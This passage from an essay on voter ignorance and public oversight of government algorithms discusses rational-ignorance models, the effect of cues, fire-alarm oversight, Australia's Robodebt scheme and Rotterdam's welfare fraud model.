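Learning also takes some people less effort than others. Someone who has worked in a benefits office, or who audits software for a living, may need almost no extra effort to learn what a fraud model does. Martinelli (2007), in *Rational ignorance and voting behavior*, lets this effort vary from voter to voter. The share of voters who learn still falls to zero as the electorate grows. But if the effort required comes arbitrarily close to zero for some voters, there is an equilibrium with some learning in an electorate of any size. In an equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. Voters are better off in this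 equilibrium than in any without learning, although they generally still learn too little.

How much these few can achieve depends on what the ignorant majority does. In the 2011 paper, Martinelli allows people to abstain. A rational voter who knows nothing has a reason to abstain if the others who vote are informed. Her vote can matter only when the others' votes are tied or one apart, and if her favourite is one vote behind, that suggests it may be the worse option. So if voters' partisan leanings are weak and some information takes very little effort to get, the uninformed abstain and a small, informed group makes the right choice.

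This no longer holds if some voters are naive, meaning that they draw no conclusions from how others vote. When they know nothing, they vote for whichever side they already favoured. If no one can get information without effort or expense, these votes far outnumber those of the few informed voters. Even rational voters then stop abstaining, because they can no longer infer much from a close count, and the option that more people favoured beforehand wins whether or not it is better. Free information for some voters can prevent this under certain conditions.

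Turnout in national elections is far above zero, so the version with naive voters looks more realistic. Caplan's objection also applies again in that version, because uninformed voters can decide the election if they lean the same way.

### Why other people's knowledge can make learning worthwhile

So far, one person's learning has given others a reason to learn less, but Heese's *On Political Information and Culture* shows that it can also give them a reason to learn more. Heese changes one assumption in Martinelli's model, so that voters see one option, A, as better before anyone investigates, instead of seeing both as equally good. Everyone who stays uninformed votes for A.

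Say option A is a party that will leave a benefits agency's software alone, and B is a party that will change it. A fifth of the voters vote for A without looking into the matter, and the rest follow their hints. If the software is harmful and the hints are no better than coin tosses, A gets 60 per cent of the vote. If the hints are right 55 per cent of the time, A gets 56 per cent, and if they are right 60 per cent of the time, it gets 52. As the others learn more, A's lead shrinks and one more informed vote becomes more likely to decide the election. Economists call learning a complement in this case, because its value to you rises as others do more of it.

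If the software is harmless, the same learning takes A from 60 to 64 and then 68 per cent, so an extra vote matters less. Voters don't know which case they are in, so they have to weigh the two. Heese finds that the balance depends on how many people vote uninformed and how accurate the others already are. When nearly everybody follows a hint, more learning by others always weakens a voter's reason to learn.

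Because voters can have more reason to learn when others do, the same electorate can have two equilibria. In the high-information equilibrium, people learn enough for the better option to win almost every time in a large electorate. In the low-information equilibrium, they also learn a little, but A wins almost every time even when B is better. Both exist even if the first bits of information take as little effort to acquire as in Martinelli's most favourable case, and Heese gives an example with only 21 voters. The low-information equilibrium disappears only if voters regard the two options as exactly equal in advance, as Martinelli's main model assumed. His optimistic result therefore shows only that a large electorate can choose well.

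Which of the two equilibria a society ends up in depends on what people expect of each other. Heese calls these expectations political culture. He points to research on citizens who follow the news as a civic duty, and on others who expect anything important to reach them through friends or social media. Making information easier to get may not move a society to the other equilibrium if people still expect each other to stay uninformed.

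The mathematics is sound, but it's doubtful that culture works this way in national elections. In the model, people learn more because a closer race gives their vote a better chance of deciding it. If that chance doubles from 1 in 60 million to 1 in 30 million, a selfish voter still has no practical reason to read anything. A sense of duty could well get a voter to read, but she would do so without calculating how close the race is.

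### What happened when researchers gave voters the facts

Heese suggests that his model may explain why voter-information campaigns have had so little effect, and cites a large set of coordinated experiments reported in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019). The teams planned seven randomised trials in six developing countries and completed six, one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico and two in Uganda. The seventh, in India, ran into practical difficulties. Within the two months before an election, the teams used flyers, text messages or videos to give individual voters facts about how their politicians had performed, such as irregularities in municipal spending or the quality of public services.

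Voters in the trials had much to learn, since their prior beliefs about how politicians had performed were almost unrelated to actual performance (a correlation of 0.053). The researchers pooled 24,007 observations and divided voters by whether the facts were better or worse than they had expected.

Good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.62 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19). Bad news, which would be expected to lower support, raised it by an estimated 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The pooled trials could reliably detect a change in about five votes out of every hundred, so they might have missed a smaller effect that would still matter in a close race. The researchers also reran the analysis in thousands of other ways that their plans might have allowed, and almost none showed a significant effect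 on vote choice.

Dunning and colleagues explain the result differently from Heese. In Heese's model, people who get a useful hint act on it, but too few choose to get one. The trials gave voters information, but on average it did not change what they thought of their politicians' honesty or effort, and how well they understood it varied a great deal between trials. The two accounts would be compatible if voters barely looked at the flyers, but the trials don't show that this happened.

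Three of the teams came closer to testing Heese's idea by also presenting the information in public, so that voters would know that others had received it too. When the researchers pooled these trials, they found a large and significant effect of good news but none of bad news, and the effect came mostly from one trial. In Benin, combining the information with efforts to coordinate voters across villages also made it more effective. These results fit the view that people respond more when they expect others to be informed, though a public meeting might also work through social pressure or hold people's attention better than a text message. The researchers called for a new set of trials built around public information, and did not rule out that campaigns on a much larger scale could work.

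## Acting on cues from parties, experts and watchdogs

The voter trials mostly gave people facts and left them to work out what followed. Outside experiments, people often skip the facts and go by what somebody else thinks, such as the party they usually support or a group that campaigns on the subject. Political scientists call such a cue an information shortcut, because a person can use it to choose without studying the matter. The main reply to pessimism about ignorant voters is that a voter with the right cue doesn't need detailed knowledge.

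### Five insurance measures in California

The best-known evidence comes from California, where voters in 1988 faced five rival measures on car insurance on a ballot of 29 propositions. The measures were complicated, but their sponsors were easier to tell apart. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, trial lawyers sponsored Proposition 100, and a state assemblyman and an insurance executive sponsored 101. The insurance industry sponsored 104, for no-fault insurance, and 106, to limit lawyers' fees. Proposition 103 came from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Campaigners spent more than $81 million, over three-quarters of it on the industry's side, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*.

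Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to find out how much voters knew about the measures and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed voters who also knew it. On Proposition 103, the two groups' votes were less than one percentage point apart, while poorly informed voters who did not know the industry's position were about 49 points from the well-informed group.

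Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position probably matched well-informed voters less closely than it seemed. The knowledge score gave people credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone who guessed could be counted as well informed. Under stricter scoring the two groups differ more, although poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position are still closer to the well-informed than those who did not.

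It is also unclear whether either group was right. Nader's measure passed, while the lawyers' measure and the industry's two failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* concluded that Californians hated insurance companies even more than they despised lawyers. The well-informed may have voted against the insurers like everyone else, without working out which measure would lower their premiums. Lupia counts a voter as competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information. The exit poll could compare less-informed voters only with people who knew somewhat more, and those people may not have known how each measure would work in practice either.

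### When advice is worth following

Voters can make serious mistakes without a credible cue. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) showed that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the option that leads to the result they like least. Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins explained what makes a cue credible in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*.

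Lupia (2004), in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, presents the argument as a game between a speaker and a listener. The listener has to choose between two options without knowing which is better for her. The speaker, who may lie, tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She is unsure whether he knows the answer and whether he wants what she wants.

When nothing outside the conversation keeps a speaker honest, a listener can learn from him only if she thinks he may know something she doesn't and probably shares her interests. A knowledgeable speaker tells her the truth if he shares her interests and lies if their interests conflict. If he is likely to lie, she does best to ignore him. She can't gain by doing the opposite of what he advises, because he would expect that and change his advice.

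Other safeguards can stand in for shared interests. One is verification, which in the model is a chance that the listener gets the truth whatever the speaker says. Suppose he certainly knows the answer, c is the chance that he shares her interests, and v is the chance of verification. If the two options looked equally good to her beforehand, following what she hears gives her the better one with probability

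v + (1 − v) × c

With c at 0.3 and no verification, the advice would be right only 30 per cent of the time. Raising v to 0.5 makes it right 65 per cent of the time, even though the speaker is no friendlier than before. A penalty for lying makes some lies unprofitable. It can also help if the speaker has to spend money or make an effort to be heard, because this shows the listener that the speaker has something at stake. This may be how the insurance industry's position became useful to Californians. Few of them would have taken the industry's word, but its heavy spending on advertisements against Propositions 100 and 103 showed them what it wanted to stop.

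Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory in a laboratory by paying subjects a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them heads or tails, and hidden rolls of a die determined whether he knew the result and whether he gained from the subject's success or failure. The theory predicted that subjects would follow the advice and do well when verification or the penalty for lying was strong enough. Lupia reports that in a range of such experiments, people could choose competently without detailed knowledge.

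In a telephone survey of 1,464 people, some heard that a talk-show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. Lupia concluded that the host's influence depended on whether respondents thought he knew the subject and usually agreed with them, and that sharing his ideology mattered only if it affected those two beliefs. Such beliefs are enough to persuade a listener, but a listener who is wrong about the speaker may choose badly.

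### Who benefits from shortcuts

Somin thinks that ignorant voters can't judge whom to trust. People follow opinion leaders to save effort, so they are unlikely to research the leaders, and they can't judge them by results without knowing which results the policy caused. Activists also gain status when the public takes up their cause, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. According to the theory, a listener need not know much about a speaker if lying is risky enough for the speaker. But lying is risky only if someone can catch it, and catching a false claim about what a policy will do can take years or never happen.

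Somin accepts that a party label indicates which policies a candidate favors, but finds it much less useful for judging what those policies would achieve. When there are only a few large parties, they can also agree to keep an issue out of politics. By his account, the parties of the first modern party system in the United States did this with slavery for about 25 years.

Other political scientists objected that the case for shortcuts rested on too little evidence. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) cites a critique by James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk, and Larry Bartels's warning that it is far easier to assume that shortcuts make up for ignorance than to demonstrate it. Lau and Redlawsk then tried to observe people using shortcuts.

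Across their four experiments, 657 adults voted in a mock presidential primary and then a general election. Headings about invented candidates scrolled down a screen, too many for anyone to open them all, and subjects clicked on the ones they wanted to read. The researchers recorded who looked up party, ideology, endorsements, polls and photographs. More than nine in ten subjects used each of these at least a little. The researchers also worked out each subject's "correct" vote, the candidate who best fitted the subject's preferences on the matters they had treated as important.

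In the primaries, relying heavily on party, ideology and endorsements raised the probability of a correct vote by 20 per cent among politically sophisticated subjects but lowered it by almost 21 per cent among unsophisticated ones. This is probably because a label such as "liberal" helps only people who know which positions usually go with it.

That knowledge can also mislead. In one experiment, some subjects faced an opposing candidate who was very liberal on some issues and very conservative on others. Relying on party labels raised sophisticated subjects' chance of a correct vote from about 55 to 81 per cent when the candidate was typical of the party, but lowered it from 77 to 58 per cent when the candidate was not.

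The second result comes from only 178 people. The campaigns also lasted little more than half an hour, and subjects could not discuss them with anyone, so nobody could tell them that they had misread a cue. But the same work also found that subjects who relied on party, ideology or endorsements were better at inferring a candidate's position on an issue they had not looked up. Lau and Redlawsk had earlier estimated that about 75 per cent of voters in recent presidential elections chose correctly. Lupia adds that most legislators rely on shortcuts for most of the bills they vote on, so using them is hardly a sign of incompetence.

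### Waiting for someone to complain

Legislators also need shortcuts to supervise government agencies, whose officials usually know more than legislators do. Some scholars think that delegating to these officials amounts to giving up control, while others think that oversight is enough to prevent this, as *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators go looking for faults. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures for affected people and organisations to complain, and act when somebody does.

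Waiting for complaints is not necessarily negligent. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, explain that waiting shifts the work of finding problems to people who already have a reason to do it, and that officials may behave better because they expect complaints. Voters can also rely on others to raise the alarm. The political scientist Douglas Arnold argued that because challengers search a politician's record for anything to use against her, she has to consider even voters who pay no attention.

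How useful an alarm is depends on who raises it. Cameron and Gordon discuss the economist Canice Prendergast's work on agencies whose clients complain when they are refused something but never when they get something they shouldn't have. They compare this to students, who query unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones. Someone with extreme views may complain so often that nobody listens any more. In Cameron and Gordon's own analysis, warnings from challengers can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call the warning fake, and voters will often disregard it.

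### Cues about an algorithmic decision system

A voter can use her party as a cue about a benefits agency's fraud model only if the party has a position on it. If it has none, she may guess from what the party usually stands for, but she could easily be wrong. A party that favours generous benefits might oppose the model because it delays payments to honest people, or support it because fraud discredits the benefit. Similarly, in the case of the untypical candidate, the subjects who knew most about politics did worse by trusting the party label.

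She could instead wait and punish the government if the system does harm. Somin accepts that voters can deliver "rough justice" this way when a failure is large, visible and easy to blame on particular leaders. When a model wrongly delays a few payments in each town, the failure is small, hard to see and hard to blame on particular leaders.

Experts and watchdogs are more promising, if they can get the facts. The IMA saw the DWP's classified data on nationality and had a clear reason to side with the European citizens it protects, so it met both of Lupia and McCubbins's basic conditions on that question. But nobody outside could verify its assurance, and its access didn't help a researcher who wanted to ask about age or disability.

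The department that runs a system and any company that built it usually know the most about it, and both have reasons to make it look good. A penalty for lying should help, such as the British convention that a minister who knowingly misleads parliament should offer to resign. But a penalty for lying does not stop a department from misleading people with a narrow answer that is true, as the DWP's reply to parliament about fraud referrals could have done. This cannot happen in Lupia and McCubbins's game, where the speaker can say only "better" or "worse" and so has to lie to mislead. Citizens who ask an AI assistant about the department's software face the same problem if the assistant relies on such narrow answers.

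A fire alarm may fail for benefit decisions because people who lose money, though they have every reason to complain, may not know what to complain about. A claimant whom the DWP's advances model flagged may see only an official's refusal. She cannot report a fault in software she does not know was used, so if she thinks the refusal is wrong, she will probably dispute the facts of her own case.

Even accurate complaints may be too scattered for anyone to see a pattern. Suppose a tenth of the roughly 7,000 rejections that followed the model's flags were mistaken, and a tenth of the people affected wrote to their member of parliament. The 650 or so members would receive 70 letters between them, so most would get none and hardly any would get two. A member who got one would reasonably treat it as a single official's mistake. A charity that collected all 70 might notice that many came from people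 of the same nationality, but it would still need to know how many people of that nationality had applied.

An opposition politician who took up the charity's findings would need evidence that voters could check with little effort, such as the rates for protected groups that the DWP left out of its reply to parliament. Without such evidence, the public would have to decide whether to trust the charity or the department.

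Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. A refusal letter could state that software had selected the case for review, and the body that hears appeals could count how often such refusals turn out to be wrong. Other errors would still produce no complaints. A claimant whose money arrives three weeks late may never learn that a flag caused the delay, and nobody complains about a fraudulent request that the model let through. To find these errors, an auditor would have to take a random sample of flagged and unflagged requests and check them by hand.

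## Choosing not to learn and being unable to understand

Downs described a person who knows there is more to learn but decides it isn't worth the effort. A claimant who never hears that a flag delayed her money has made no such decision. Some of Downs's critics think most political ignorance is like hers. They call this radical ignorance, meaning that people don't know there is something relevant they are missing. Other people want to learn how a system works but can't, because the agency keeps it secret or because it is too complicated to follow.

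### Do voters choose to be ignorant?

Downs, Somin and Caplan all treat ignorance as a response to incentives. Caplan extends the idea to mistakes, since a voter has little reason to give up a comforting mistake about immigration if her vote won't decide the policy. In Cato Unbound's *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (2013), Jeffrey Friedman objects that these incentives work only on people who know that one vote hardly counts, and he sees little sign that voters know this. In surveys he cites, 70 per cent of American voters said that their votes "really matter", and 89 per cent gave influencing government policy as an important reason for voting. He had never taught a politics course in which more than one or two students had heard that their vote might not be decisive.

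Friedman also argues from the way people vote. Someone who knew she had learned too little, by her own standards, would have no basis for choosing a candidate and might as well choose at random. Hardly anyone does this in a major election, so voters must think they know enough. In a Pew poll from July 2012, four months before the presidential election, 90 per cent said they already knew what they needed to know about Obama, and 69 per cent said so about Romney. In Friedman's view, these voters don't suspect how complex society is, so they can't have weighed whether learning about it was worth the effort.

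Friedman and the political scientist Stephen Bennett make the same criticism of Caplan in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* (2008), where they call the public's economic errors "simply mistaken" rather than rational or irrational. In *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Friedman gives the example of people who support foreign aid, who may just never have come across the economist Peter Bauer's arguments that it does harm.

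Somin replies in Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013) that how much knowledge is "enough" depends on the stakes. He was content to call *The Hunger Games* probably the best film of 2012 without having seen most of its competitors, but he would have studied them far more carefully if he alone had to award the Oscar. A voter who says she knows enough may mean enough for a choice that will probably change nothing. She doesn't need to have calculated the odds, just as traders didn't need economists to explain comparative advantage to them. Friedman still maintains in Cato Unbound's *Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance* (2013) that nobody has explained why supposedly underinformed people don't vote at random. Somin's film example seems to me a good explanation, though it doesn't show that voters think this way.

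Somin's best evidence is ignorance of simple facts. In 2010, two-thirds of Americans did not know that the economy had grown over the previous year, although most called the economy the most important issue in the election. Anyone who cares about the economy can see that its growth is relevant, but many of these people presumably believed that it had shrunk, so they would not have realized that they didn't know. The example is also weak evidence about algorithmic decision systems, which are in the news far less than economic growth.

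In *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical* (2023), the philosopher Adam Gibbons argues that the two accounts are compatible. Downs defined a rational person as someone who can rank her options and consistently picks the one she ranks highest, whatever her reasons for the ranking. A person who finds the news stressful, or who would rather play football, can therefore be rationally ignorant without ever having thought about whether her vote might break a tie.

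Gibbons suggests that each account fits different facts. Someone who hears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan, and looks no further, has chosen not to learn more. Hardly anyone has chosen to ignore the academic literature on the Lockean proviso, John Locke's condition on acquiring property, because hardly anyone knows it exists. By the same test, a person who has never heard of the DWP's advances model is radically ignorant of it, while a person who saw a headline about it and read no further is rationally ignorant of how it works.

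He also thinks that one person's ignorance can be both rational and radical. People respond to incentives without noticing, so a subject may never cross someone's mind because knowing about it has never done them any good. This is plausible, but it makes the rational account hard to refute, since almost any harmless gap in knowledge could count as an unconscious response to incentives. Testing the account requires changing the incentive and seeing whether people learn.

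### Paying people for right answers

For *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (2008), Prior and Lupia put 14 questions to about 1,200 adults over the internet in the last weeks of the 2004 American presidential campaign. Most of the questions were about campaign matters such as the unemployment rate and John Kerry's tax plans. They promised a random half of the sample a dollar for each right answer. They also gave a random half 24 hours to finish, while everyone else had one minute per question. The table gives the average number of right answers in the four groups.

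| | One minute per question | 24 hours for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| One dollar per right answer | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Nobody can look up much in a minute, so the rise from 4.5 to 5.0 mostly reflects people trying harder to remember. Prior and Lupia conclude that ordinary surveys underestimate what the public knows. Payment alone did not help the people who followed politics least, who got 3.5 right without it and 3.3 with it, presumably because they had nothing more to remember. Similar people who were both paid and given a full day got 4.6 right.

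So people with little interest in politics can find things out if somebody asks them a definite question and gives them a reason to look. This favours Downs and Somin. But once people had a day to answer, payment raised the average score by only 0.2 correct answers, and the average person in the paid group earned less than six of the 14 dollars available. At 20 dollars an hour, a dollar pays for three minutes of searching, which should have been plenty to find out how long a senator serves. Some of the other questions probably took longer to look up in 2004. Some people may also have felt sure of a wrong answer and not searched at all, as Friedman would expect. We can't tell from the scores which happened more often.

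The experiment could not test radical ignorance in its purest form, because a person who reads a question about the estate tax learns that there is something to know about it. The economist Anthony Evans and Friedman hold that incentives cannot affect radical ignorance, but Gibbons points out that they make a partial exception for people who are paid directly to learn something. He concludes that money can overcome radical ignorance if whoever pays can specify what to learn, but nobody is offering to pay British voters to read about the advances model. Choosing where to live, which Somin favours as a spur to learning, gives people a reason to search much more widely, but it doesn't direct them to a fact they don't know exists.

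### Thinking that one understands

People also overrate their knowledge of things they have heard of. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how each device works, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities.

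In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain how policies such as cap and trade for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards, participants rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions on the policies. Those who listed reasons for their positions instead did not become more moderate. In three preregistered replications published by Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio in 2021, participants also reported understanding less after trying to explain a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate.

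The finding that held up supports Friedman. These people thought they already understood the policy, and found out otherwise only when they had to explain it. They had not decided that understanding it was too much trouble. People can easily make the same mistake about benefits software. "The computer checks your income against tax records" sounds like an explanation, and a person could accept it for years without asking which weeks the income belonged to.

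Friedman's kind of ignorance also looks easier to dispel than he suggests, at least for things people have heard of, since trying to explain a policy for a few minutes can show people that they don't understand it. Somin similarly argues that if ignorance were mostly inadvertent, warnings might reduce it, just as health warnings persuaded many people to stop smoking. A person who realizes she doesn't understand a policy may still decide that learning more isn't worth the time, in which case her ignorance is now rational, even if it was inadvertent before.

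### What a stronger incentive can't overcome

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), explains why an algorithm may remain opaque even to people who want to understand it. A company or government may keep it secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. Most outsiders also lack the skill to read code. Even a skilled reader who has the code may be unable to follow how a model learned from data reaches a result, because the model combines very many inputs in ways that don't match human reasoning.

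A stronger incentive works best against lack of skill, since someone with enough at stake can take a course or hire an expert. It helps less with secrecy, although a determined organisation may sue for access, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did over Medicare. Money and effort only partly overcome complexity. Experts may be able to say which inputs tend to raise a risk score but not explain in plain words why one particular person got hers. Gibbons compares offering an incentive in such cases to offering someone a fortune to play the drums as well as Tomas Haake, of the metal band Meshuggah. He thinks that whether incentives will work depends more on how complex the facts are than on whether people's ignorance of them is rational or radical.

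In 2026, researchers still cannot fully explain why the largest models respond as they do, though they can trace some of the steps by which a language model arrives at an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that one such method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The tools have presumably improved since then. Software that scores benefit claimants can be far simpler, and some of it doesn't learn from data.

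### Robodebt

The calculation behind Australia's Robodebt scheme was mostly division. The Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover overpayments from welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator, explains that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. The software compared the income recipients had declared with what employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly across fortnights, the periods for which Australia calculates benefits.

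Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, at 2,000 dollars a fortnight. She then lost her job, lived on benefits for the second half, and correctly declared no income. The system would average her pay over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight. It would then treat her as having earned 13,000 dollars while she was on benefits, and demand back money she had been entitled to.

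In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explains that averaging assumed people's earnings were stable throughout the year. This was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Anyone who can divide by 26 can see the fault, so neither lack of skill nor complexity hid it for long. But a recipient saw the debt without the division that produced it. She might well have assumed that the government's records were better than hers, and she could need payslips from years earlier to prove otherwise.

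Recipients, welfare advocates and journalists did work out what was wrong with Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public was already criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. Public understanding of the fault came about three years too early to explain why the scheme ended. Court action had more to do with it, as the government conceded a test case in November 2019 that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for one recipient, Deanna Amato.

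Secrecy did hide the legal problem. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts the commission's finding that the scheme was known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, had ruled against averaging in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It took a commission with legal powers to bring out what officials had known, which no voter could have done, however strong her incentive. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) says the commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents in response, and heard from 115 witnesses.

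### Rotterdam's fraud model

In Rotterdam the system itself was hard to understand. From 2017 the city used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative journalism group, the model took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. *Rotterdam Risk Scores* describes how it passed these through 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted a person by a series of tests and gave her a number, and the model combined the numbers into a risk score.

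Some of the inputs came from caseworkers' impressions. According to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, one caseworker noted that a woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle" were unsuitable for a job application, and such remarks influenced the algorithm. The inputs did not explicitly include race, ethnicity or place of birth, but language skills can stand in for ethnicity.

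The recipients could not have investigated this themselves. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them, and that some of its data risked producing biased results. 1619 Education, which republished the WIRED investigation, reports both findings.

Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED used freedom of information law to get the code, the training data and the model itself. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, reports that Rotterdam officials sent them key information by accident, and that most municipalities are less forthcoming. (Feathers writes that the city used the algorithm to deny people benefits, but Lighthouse Reports describes it as flagging people for investigation, which fits the rest of the evidence better.) Even with the files,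 the reporters had to take the model apart and run experiments on it before they could show that it appeared to discriminate by gender and language skill.

A less technical reader might have become suspicious much sooner. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that one could have identified the biases before the city used the model, by examining its input categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. A list of 315 inputs is long but readable, and someone who found language skills on it would have had good reason to ask questions. She could not have learned from the list how far language skills raised a score, or for whom, because the trees combine each input with others.

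Rotterdam may not have needed such a complicated model. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam later built a model with only 15 inputs, using a type of algorithm designed to be understandable. Amsterdam's task was different, since it was screening applications, but its simpler model suggests that much of the opacity in Rotterdam was a design choice. A city council can demand a simpler model without understanding the complicated one.

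### If incentives rise, costs fall or agencies must disclose

The explanations lead to different expectations about what would help:

| Change | If people choose not to learn | If they don't know what they are missing | If the system is too complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning pays more | They learn once the return exceeds the effort | Little changes unless someone tells them what there is to learn | Experts try harder and get partial answers |
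| Learning takes less effort | They learn once the effort falls below the return | Little changes, because they aren't looking | Little changes unless the tools for explaining models improve |
| The law compels disclosure | Few read it, but those with large stakes do | It helps if it reaches them without their asking | Specialists can test the system, and others have to trust them |

Political knowledge has barely changed for decades, even though the internet has already made learning much easier. Friedman and Somin each cite this as evidence against the other's explanation. Friedman argues in Cato Unbound's *Rational Ignorance Can’t Explain Voter Behavior* (2013) that if ignorance depended on how hard information was to get, it should have declined as information became far easier to get. Somin answers that having so much information available should have made people aware of how much they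 didn't know, so radical ignorance should have declined too.

The arithmetic of a single vote answers Friedman's objection to Somin's side. In the earlier example, ten hours of study cost the selfish voter 200 dollars and returned about 0.0002 cents. Even if technology cut that cost a thousandfold, to 20 cents, it would be 100,000 times the return, and she would still have no reason to study. But people who think they already know enough would also ignore the new information, so we should expect stagnant knowledge under either account.

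An agency could run a better test on claimants whose cases a model had selected. It could tell a random half of them about the selection, and separately offer a random half a short, plain explanation of how to challenge the result. If the notice alone led many more people to ask questions, the claimants who weren't told had mostly been radically ignorant. If people responded only when they also got the explanation, effort had been the main obstacle.

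The form of disclosure matters for the same reason. A public record helps only people who know to look it up, whereas a letter reaches the person it concerns. If Robodebt's letters had shown the calculation behind each debt, many recipients could have found the error themselves. Printing the 500 decision trees in Rotterdam's model would not have helped anyone on welfare there, but a recipient could have checked a list of the facts the city held about her and corrected any errors. People with the skill and the legal right to see the model could have tested it for bias.

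## Following politics for enjoyment or identity

Few people have the skill or the legal right to test a benefits model, but many follow politics for hours a day. Downs argued that people have little reason to follow politics, but he allowed that they might seek information because they enjoy it. Someone who likes reading about politics doesn't mind the time it takes, so she may keep reading even though her vote is very unlikely to matter, but she has no reason to choose the parts that would make her a better voter.

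### Politics as a hobby

In *Politics is for Power, Not Consumption*, the political scientist Eitan Hersh uses the term "political hobbyism" for following politics for entertainment or emotional satisfaction rather than to gain influence. In 2018 he asked a representative sample of Americans how much time they spent on politics in a typical day. A third said two hours or more, and four-fifths of that group spent none of the time on real political work, only on things like following the news, using social media and complaining to friends. So about 27 per cent of Americans were spending at least 730 hours a year on politics without trying to change anything, compared with the ten hours that the voter in the earlier example was considering giving.

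Men made up 56 per cent of those who spent two hours a day on politics but did no volunteering, while women made up 66 per cent of those who did some. Publishers Weekly's review of Hersh's book, *Politics Is for Power*, gives the sample as 1,000 people, so the second figure rests on fewer than 70 of them and could easily be ten points out. In a radio interview, Hidden Brain's *Passion Isn’t Enough*, Hersh said that sometimes almost half of the people whom public records show as non-voters claim to have voted, and that college-educated news followers do this a lot. If they also exaggerate their volunteering, the share who do none is even higher than he found.

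A larger survey from late 2025 had similar results. *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life* (Shearer, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 5,393 adults into four groups by how they take part in public life.

| Group | Share of adults | Follow national news at least somewhat closely | Contacted an elected official in the past year | Say they voted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
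| Mobilizers | 9% | 95% | 65% | 87% |
| Connectors | 28% | 88% | 13% | 87% |
| Spectators | 31% | 84% | 7% | 49% |
| Outsiders | 31% | 41% | 3% | 41% |

When the groups are weighted by size, about 72 per cent of adults follow national news and about 13 per cent had contacted an official. The Spectators look most like Hersh's hobbyists. In the week before the survey, 85 per cent of them had shared news or chatted about it privately online, yet only half say they voted. But following the news "somewhat closely" may take only ten minutes a day, so many Spectators are probably not hobbyists in his sense. The Mobilizers, who are the most politically active, also follow the news the most, so following the news doesn't seem to keep people from acting.

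### Self-expression

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued in their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision* that voting is less like buying something than like cheering at a match. A fan doesn't shout because she thinks it will change the score. In the notation used earlier, a vote is then worth

p × V + E − C

where E is the satisfaction of expressing support and C is now the cost of voting. The voter gets E whoever wins. If her chance of deciding the election is 1 in 60 million, one cent's worth of satisfaction outweighs a result worth 600,000 dollars to her. She may therefore vote for a policy that she would reject if the choice were hers alone.

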